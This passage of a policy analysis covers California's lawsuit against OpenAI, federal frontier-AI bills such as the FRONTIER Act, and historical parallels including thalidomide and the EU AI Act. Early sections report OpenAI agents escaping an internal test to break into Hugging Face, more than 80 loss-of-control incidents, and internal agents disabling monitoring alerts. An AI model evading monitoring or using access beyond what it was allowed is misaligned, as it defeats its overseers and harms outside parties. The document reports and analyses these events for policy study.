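Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement separately.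 For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the break-in "one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but Bonta says he cannot tell because OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Still, his office learned about the 80 incidents through an investigation that followed a public scandal. Under a broader reporting duty, the state could have learned about the serious ones as they happened.

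The complaint also mentions an episode that fits SB 53's deception category better than the break-in does. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exception for evaluations would probably not apply, since OpenAI was using these agents, not testing them. The state would still need to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

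A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, which is misleading because the agents escaped from an internal test. Rules that apply only once a company releases a model would therefore not have covered the incident.

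OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures support his point that the problem is widespread, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks or misdescribed its precautions. That allegation depends on what OpenAI's own staff knew and said. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

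## Federal bills before and after the break-in

The same two House members published one frontier AI proposal five weeks before the July 2026 break-in and another ten days after it, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. By December 1, 2026, Congress had passed neither proposal and none of the rival bills.

### Attempts to override state laws

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would have threatened SB 53, which California was still debating, and the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had just passed. A second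 attempt to pass a moratorium, attached to the annual defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depended on the lawsuits and on how much states wanted the money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Illinois still passed SB 315 five months after the order.

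### The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, a text that legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. The draft, titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have put federal duties on frontier developers and overridden many state laws on AI development.

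The duties in the bipartisan draft resembled those in the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, the same deadline as in California. The frameworks would have had to cover internal use, including the risk that a model would get around oversight.

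The draft went further than the states on outside audits. Illinois' legislature had just passed an annual audit requirement, and IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the federal draft a large expansion of that idea. Licensed auditors would have audited each large developer every six months. They would have had full access to its records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

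In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call found nothing in the text to distinguish this from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could override all three laws. The draft would also have overridden California's training-data law, AB 2013.

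Most of the criticism was about preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Democrats who led a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

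### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split up their draft, and the frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to the congressional action history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June 2026, probably because the firm confused the bill with the earlier draft.

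The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published framework; an annual compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
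| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The spending test would cover some companies that are not subject to the heavier state duties. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue that spent $2 billion on AI development over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill, but not under SB 53. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous.

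A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The state laws do not set such requirements.

#### Outside assessments

The annual compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act is similar to the one in Illinois' law. The assessment for the largest companies is stricter because the assessor must also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

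A model passes the assessment if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This standard could be weak. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. If an assessor simply multiplied the two, the expected loss would be $100 million, and a model with billions of dollars in expected benefits would pass easily. Nobody can reliably measure such a probability, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

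Assessors would report at least every six months to the company and the Commerce Department. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the assessor another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Assessors would have a legal right of access to unredacted records and staff, a right METR and Redwood Research lacked when they investigated the break-in. Assessors could be sued over a catastrophe only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. That protection might attract firms to a new and risky business, but it would also remove one reason to be careful.

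#### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

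This power would have been hard to use during the break-in, which ended before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. It might have been more useful afterward, to stop OpenAI from resuming similar tests without better safeguards. But the Secretary would have had to show an impending catastrophic risk, and the bill sets the same high thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The objection is accurate when the danger is serious but not imminent. SB 1047 would have banned releasing such a model if the risk was unreasonable.

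#### Section 9(b) and state laws

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules on the use of AI or laws protecting minors, so states could probably still bring suits like California's against OpenAI.

The word "new" makes the clause ambiguous. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at existing statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the clause as stopping states from passing new laws. A court might have to decide whether an obligation in an existing statute counts as new.

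Unlike the June draft, the bill has no expiration date for preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation also points out that state laws would lose force immediately, while the federal system of assessors would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support this complaint. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the largest would not need an assessor until a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one with capacity for the work. If Section 9(b) does apply to existing statutes, the public could temporarily have less protection than it has now.

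### How much the break-in changed the bill

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in. It counts any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, as well as any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. This would close the gap in SB 53 that let the break-in go unreported.

The June draft had already moved away from the states' definition of a critical safety incident before the break-in. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a modified definition among the draft's differences from the state laws. The new 72-hour deadline may have come from New York and Illinois, which had both chosen it before the break-in.

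The emergency power is a better candidate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft, from Lori Trahan's office, does not list "imminent catastrophic risk", the concept on which the power depends, among the defined terms. The drafters therefore probably added the power between early June and late July. But the file containing the July summary, which describes the emergency orders in detail, is dated July 21, the day OpenAI first acknowledged its role and only five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The drafters could have written the power that quickly, but they may well have been working on it already.

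The break-in affected how supporters argued for the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week". She called it the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". None of the other five sponsors mentioned it in that release. The break-in probably gave the sponsors a strong example for a bill they had already mostly written.

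### New proposals to stop dangerous models

Several later proposals would also let the government stop a model, but they differ on who would decide. In September, Senate negotiators, including Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the talks. Companies would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text. Cruz described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats, not agents that escape from tests.

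The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would leave less to officials. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorization. OpenAI's agents had already done something similar, but the bill has other criteria too. Ro Khanna, who had asked Newsom to veto the much milder SB 1047, is a co-sponsor.

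Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill. Under the draft, the government could halt a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that there was a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the draft to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June, so its basic approach predates the break-in. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from a hasty or political order, but it could delay action in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary issue an order before having to defend it.

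### Liability and broader incident reports

Two bills more closely match the circumstances of the break-in. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. Both would allow lawsuits against the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents. These lawsuits would not require a billion dollars in damage, so they could help a victim like Hugging Face. They would also give developers a financial reason to secure their tests, but only if victims could find out whose agents had attacked them.

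Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to report loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have the federal standards institute write security standards for organizations that use agents. The bill mainly covers businesses that deploy agents, but the July break-in happened at the company that had trained the agents.

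### Trahan's rewrite and the federal floor

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revised bill would replace Section 9(b) with a federal floor, allowing states to keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. She had not released the full text by late November.

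The floor addresses the main criticism of both earlier versions but gives companies less of what they wanted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that argues for a single national rulebook, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, including AI laws of every kind. The three state laws on frontier models share most of their definitions, so judging the burden of complying with them by the total would overstate it. That burden could grow if more states adopted their own versions.

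A federal floor could also be hard to apply. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, a weaker requirement than the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, but SB 53's heavier duties cover some companies that the federal bill would regulate more lightly. A court would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions.

### What was new after July, and whom it would bind

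The table compares the June draft with the proposals that followed the break-in. A "yes" in the fourth column means a sponsor publicly cited the break-in, which does not prove that the break-in caused the provision.

| Provision | In the June draft? | Later proposals | Incident cited? | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Yes | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft | Yes, by Houchin for the FRONTIER Act | Training, internal use and release |
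| Outside assessments | Yes, every six months | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft | Yes, by Houchin for the FRONTIER Act | Internal use and release |
| Incident reports | Yes, within 15 days | FRONTIER Act, within 72 hours; Cantwell's framework; Trahan's rewrite | Yes, by Houchin for the FRONTIER Act | All stages, including internal tests |
| Emergency orders | Apparently not | FRONTIER Act; court orders in Anthropic's draft | Yes, by Houchin for the FRONTIER Act | Training, internal use and release in the FRONTIER Act; release and use in Anthropic's draft |
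| Duty of care and power to block a release | No | Senate draft | No known citation | Design and release |
| Pause on advanced development | No | Sanders-Casar bill | No known citation | Training and release |
| Liability for hacking by agents | No | Hawley-Murphy bill; CLAIM Act | No known citation, but Crowell & Moring discuss both in light of recent breaches by agents | Any stage at which an agent causes harm |
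| Rules on recursive self-improvement | No | Trahan's rewrite | No known citation | Internal research |
| Override of state laws | Yes, for three years | FRONTIER Act, without an end date; Senate draft; Anthropic's draft, in part; Trahan's rewrite, for weaker laws only | Not applicable | Mostly laws on developers |

The most important change is the wider range of powers to stop a model. The June draft relied on disclosure, audits and penalties, whereas several later proposals would let officials or judges intervene before a disaster. Most of the new duties would still fall on developers. The Senate draft's blocking power would apply at release, so it would not have stopped an internal test like OpenAI's. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply to such a test. The liability bills could too, in principle, if the test's agents harmed an outsider.

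### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, so many voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than dangerous models.

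All unfinished bills expire when the new Congress takes office in January 2027. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan lists no action since the bill went to committee in July, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will control the House committees, which favors Trahan's version over Obernolte's. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republican senators would have to support the bill. President Trump could then veto it. Overriding a veto would take 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone voted, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

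The most likely obstacle to a federal law is preemption, or whether it would override state laws. The White House wants a light national standard, while Trahan now wants stricter state laws to remain in force. The parties are closer on what developers should have to do. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits. A narrow law on incident reports and audits therefore looks more achievable than a pause on AI development, but it would still have to settle what happens to state laws.

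Investigations will probably come before legislation, because committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Democrats have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond.

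States may still act first. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the same elections, which makes further laws like those in California, New York and Illinois more likely. Scott Wiener, who won a seat in the U.S. House, has proposed federal safety standards with independent verification and fines, a plan closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

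## Why the frontier laws came before any incident

California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier laws before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Much research on how governments take up new issues suggests that an incident would come first, because disasters often bring neglected subjects to lawmakers' attention. At least five explanations for this order are plausible, and the history of the bills gives some evidence on each.

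### Focusing events and ready proposals

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the standard account of when new laws become possible by interviewing people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington. He described policymaking as three largely separate streams: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists develop, and the state of politics. A law can pass when the streams meet during a short "window of opportunity". Policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and try to attach it to a problem while the window is open.

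A window can open because an indicator changes, such as the unemployment rate, or because of a focusing event. Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, would limit the term to disasters and crises. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or is a sign that worse harm could follow, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event mattered until later. In his research, he looked for effects in the two years after an event.

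A law passed after a disaster may draw on proposals that predate it. Birkland points out that the political right had wanted many provisions of the USA Patriot Act for years before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress passed the act long before the 9/11 Commission investigated what had gone wrong. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that prepared text matters because attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to design a solution from scratch. They add that most windows for policy change close before anyone uses them.

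Governments sometimes act on harms that have not yet happened. Rob DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* studies American debates over nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming, in which people worried about a catastrophe before one occurred. The frontier laws are unusual among AI laws, but there are similar cases in other areas of policy.

Legislators may also have needed less of a shock to act on AI than on older subjects. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it. Disasters can help break these monopolies, but in 2023 frontier AI was so new that no agency or legislative committee had a settled claim to it, so a state senator with a bill did not face one.

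### Five explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Victims can name a deployer but not a training decision | Victims and their families campaign for rules on users, platforms and deployers | Victims winning rules on how developers train models |
| A few advocates had draft text and willing sponsors | The same groups and wording turn up in several states, whatever has just happened there | Unconnected legislators writing similar bills |
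| The successful bills wrote company practice into law | Bills fail or shrink if they demand more than leading developers already do | A demanding bill passing, or a modest one failing |
| The laws covered few companies | Narrow bills meet little opposition, and broad ones meet more | Heavy opposition to a narrow bill |
| Legislators were responding to ChatGPT, expert warnings and test results | Bills follow these events closely and cite them | Bills passing after attention has moved elsewhere |

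These explanations can all be partly true. Some concern why anyone wrote a frontier bill, and others concern why a governor signed it.

### Victims and training decisions

Sewell Setzer's mother could sue the company whose chatbot he had used, and the students in the deepfake cases knew that classmates had used nudify tools. Lawmakers responded by imposing duties on publishers, platforms and chatbot operators. No family could trace a harm to a decision in a training run, because training happens inside a company and affects the public only through a product.

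California's training-data law, AB 2013, fits the prediction that people will seek rules on training when they can see how it affects them. Authors believed that developers had copied their books during training, although the timing does not prove that their complaints led to the bill.

This explains why harm-driven laws mostly left training alone, but not why legislators regulated training when no victims had asked them to. There was no obvious public demand either. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. The public was too divided to have forced a reluctant legislature to act.

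### Advocates with a text

There is strong evidence that a small network spread the bills from state to state. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Secure AI Project worked on SB 53 and then on the Illinois law. CSIS reports that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts. It also found that many of the same civil society groups worked on both the state bills and the European Union's code of practice, and that some of these groups shared philanthropic funders.

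Senator Wiener's handling of SB 53 closely fits Cairney's (2017) description of a successful policy entrepreneur, who frames a problem, has a solution ready, and exploits policymakers' motive and opportunity to choose it. Wiener already had most of a solution from SB 1047. When Newsom's experts published their report in June 2025, he added safety frameworks to SB 53 within three weeks. The experts may have been thinking similarly, since they recommend "acting on open policy windows" in one of their section headings.

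New York fits this pattern less well because Assemblymember Bores had studied SB 1047 but wrote his own first draft, which he sent to the developers. Companies also supplied text. CSIS notes that Anthropic explicitly offered its 2025 transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators, while other companies wrote their frameworks for their own use.

A more serious limitation is that the work of advocates explains why legislators had bills to vote on, but not which bills became law. SB 1047 and Utah's HB 286 had well-prepared supporters but failed. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still in earlier stages when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026.

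### Company practice as the limit

The enacted laws suggest that developers' existing practices roughly limited what legislators could require. A shutdown requirement was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and CSIS found no such requirement in the later bills it examined from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Legislators in California and New York also added outside audit requirements to their bills and later removed them.

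However, this pattern depends heavily on two governors. The legislatures of California and New York both voted to ban the release of dangerous models, but Governor Newsom vetoed California's ban and Governor Hochul negotiated the removal of New York's. Low compliance costs therefore better explain what a governor would sign than what legislators would support.

This pattern has exceptions. Illinois enacted an annual audit requirement that went beyond common practice, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Utah's HB 286 failed even though it didn't require audits, probably more because of White House opposition than the cost of compliance.

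"Company practice" also means the practice of the more careful companies. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven developers reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The other four would have had to do substantial work to match them, but the California and New York laws let each developer choose its own tests, so a company could comply without doing all of that work.

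### The small number of companies

In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch AI's estimates to count the models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It found three from two companies: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The fate of Colorado's much broader AI Act supports the idea that narrow laws survive because few businesses have a reason to fight them.

A law that binds few companies can still make many others feel threatened, and SB 1047 is a strong example. It would have covered no more models than SB 53, yet most of the technology industry opposed it, including many people who would have had few or no duties under it.

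There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the explanation. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. By that reasoning, five rich companies should be able to mount a formidable campaign if they want to, and the super PAC Leading the Future fits this argument. Narrow coverage probably helped the frontier laws only after legislators had removed the duties that the largest developers disliked most.

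### Alarm without a disaster

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2023, according to CSIS, AI safety was a leading concern for many governments and developers. OpenAI called for licensing powerful models, and world governments held a summit on AI safety. Wiener outlined his first frontier bill in September 2023, and committee staff later quoted experts' warnings from that year in their analyses of SB 1047.

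None of this meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because no community suffered a sudden harm. It fits Kingdon's broader account better. ChatGPT was a symbol that caught on, and test results work like an indicator because they can show a risk growing, as when a developer reports that its model is close to being able to help novices make a biological weapon.

Attention had shifted away from AI safety by the time the laws passed. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The third international summit, held in Paris that February, was called the AI Action Summit, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. California and New York enacted their laws later that year. The alarm of 2023 therefore does not explain the laws by itself, since advocates and sponsors kept the proposals alive after it had faded.

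The best evidence that a capability can change policy without a disaster comes from 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then considered government review of such models before release, despite its general opposition to AI regulation. The resulting order in June was voluntary, but the administration also issued an export control directive blocking access to Mythos for non-U.S. citizens. Illinois legislators were considering SB 315 in the same months, and one of its sponsors cited Mythos. Most of that law's text was older than the model, though, so Mythos is more likely to have won votes for the bill than to have shaped its provisions.

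### Laws as a barrier to rivals

Large developers might also support regulation because it would cost their rivals more than it costs them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI's request in August 2026 for a stronger SB 53 revived this suspicion. OpenAI's earlier support for licensing is further evidence, since requiring a license is one of the most direct ways to keep newcomers out of a market.

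Open-weight developers would find it especially hard to meet any duty to monitor how people use a model, because they cannot monitor the copies that other people run.

The companies' conduct is the main evidence against this reading. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, and its president helped fund a super PAC that campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor. A company that wanted a legal barrier to competitors would have had good reason to welcome at least one of those bills. The enacted laws also make a poor barrier because they spare companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the heavier duties. California legislators raised that threshold during negotiations, which exempted more potential rivals. Anthropic's proposal likewise covered only the largest developers.

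Anthropic may have had a competitive reason to ask California legislators about lowering the computing threshold, since a lower threshold could bring smaller competitors under the law. It also had a safety reason, because one of its incidents had involved a smaller model.

The argument is more convincing in a narrower form, which is that large developers want their large competitors to disclose as much as they do. This would explain Anthropic's support for SB 53 without assuming that it wanted to keep start-ups out. It is unclear from the public record how much each company was motivated by safety and how much by competition.

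### Kefauver's drug bill and thalidomide

The drug law of 1962 passed only after a disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began investigating drug prices in 1959 as chair of the Senate's Antitrust and Monopoly Subcommittee. In April 1961 he introduced S. 1552 to lower drug prices. One provision would have required companies to license their drug patents to competitors.

The price provisions of S. 1552 were in trouble before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. Senator James Eastland, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1962) that his committee had rejected compulsory licensing because witnesses warned that it would discourage research. The committee also dropped a stricter test for drug patents and a requirement to file patent agreements with the government. On July 19, 1962, it sent the full Senate a weaker bill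 that lacked much of what Kefauver wanted.

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug because the safety data were inadequate, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). The manufacturer had nevertheless distributed it to 1,200 American physicians. The agency linked the drug to birth defects in 17 children born in the United States.

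Congress then moved quickly. President Kennedy proposed seven amendments on August 4, and Eastland's committee unanimously recommended a set of changes on August 20. Both chambers passed the final bill without a dissenting vote, and Kennedy signed it on October 10, 67 days after proposing his amendments.

Most accounts credit thalidomide for the law's passage. The historian Richard McFadyen wrote in his introduction to the National Library of Medicine's oral history *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) that there would probably have been no law without the tragedy. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the national shock rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation. A weaker law might have passed anyway, given the committee's approval in July.

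#### What the disaster added to the text

The law's best-known requirement, that manufacturers prove a new drug is effective as well as safe, has little to do with thalidomide. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, but it harmed unborn children. The idea for the requirement was also older. Ellenbogen, who drafted drug bills for the federal health department, recalled that the department had been considering it before Kefauver proposed any legislation. Officials mentioned it at Kefauver's hearings, and he put it in his bill.

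Other provisions match the disaster more closely. Eastland's summary of the amended bill includes powers to take a drug off the market immediately if it posed an imminent hazard and to demand records from tests of experimental drugs. Time reported that manufacturers would have to test drugs on animals, including pregnant ones, before giving them to people. The FDA also lists informed consent for participants in drug trials, and says it drafted some of the added provisions specifically to prevent another thalidomide disaster. Eastland did not mark every new clause, so some of these provisions may have had earlier versions.

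The thalidomide disaster did not keep the price provisions in the bill. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that lawmakers had removed most of them by the time it passed. Lawmakers also left out controls on barbiturates and amphetamines, which Kennedy had also requested, because another committee was considering them. The disaster thus helped proposals that officials already had and that the public could associate with dangerous medicine.

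An earlier disaster had changed the text more. Ellenbogen recalled that the rules on new drugs entered the 1938 drug law "almost accidentally", after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. The bill had already been through a fight lasting three Congresses.

#### The comparison with AI

Kefauver's original bill resembles SB 1047 more than SB 53. It threatened profits across the drug industry, and most of its price provisions failed even after a disaster. Leading manufacturers found the safety and effectiveness requirements easier to accept. Time predicted that the law would make little difference to the top companies, whose standards were already high, but would raise costs for weaker competitors and might put a few out of business. Those who argue that frontier laws are a barrier to rivals make the same prediction about AI companies.

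The July 2026 break-in has had a much smaller effect than thalidomide did. California's legislature ended its session without amending SB 53, and Congress had passed no frontier law by December 1. A better parallel may be the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed nobody. Birkland found that the nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss the accident in Congress than the oil industry was to discuss the Exxon Valdez spill. Nuclear companies could argue that their backup systems had worked.

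OpenAI cannot easily make that argument, because Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew about it. But the break-in injured no one and produced no memorable pictures. If lawmakers take the full two years in Birkland's period, they could still be responding to it in July 2028.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and organized it mainly around the uses of AI. According to CSIS, the European Union scrambled in 2023 to modify the act to deal with generative models. The version enacted in June 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. As in the American states, legislators adopted these requirements before any model had caused a catastrophe.

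The European case is good evidence that a new product can change a law without harming anyone first. The bill was already moving through the legislature, so supporters of model rules did not have to find a sponsor or start a new bill. The case is also some evidence that company practice limited the laws. Representatives of the member states were reluctant to regulate frontier developers at all. Negotiators never considered a mandatory shutdown power, and they left the details to a voluntary code of practice that companies helped to shape.

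The small number of companies covered is a weaker explanation in Europe, where the law covers more models. The EU's computing threshold for its heavier duties is ten times lower than the American one, and CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026. Basic duties on documentation and copyright start even lower, at 10^23 operations.

The European rules, however, were not developed independently of the American ones. EU negotiators used the computing threshold in Biden's executive order as a benchmark for their own. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's code, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and the California report. The leading developers lobbied in both places. CSIS concludes that the American and European rules developed together, and doubts that the United States simply copied Europe. The two sets of rules could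 therefore have the same causes, and their similarity does not show which cause mattered most.

### How the order of events affected the laws' contents

Legislators wrote the frontier laws before any disaster had occurred, so they had to imagine the failures they wanted to prevent. They relied on predictions about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set thresholds of casualties and damage. Unlike the legislators behind SB 243, they had no victims to whom they could give a right to sue.

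The lack of a known failure also encouraged rules for gathering information. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system for reporting harmful events mainly to monitor AI after deployment, but the first major incident happened during an internal test. SB 53 covers unreleased models, but it requires an injury before a loss of control becomes reportable. A law written after the break-in would have been much less likely to include that requirement.

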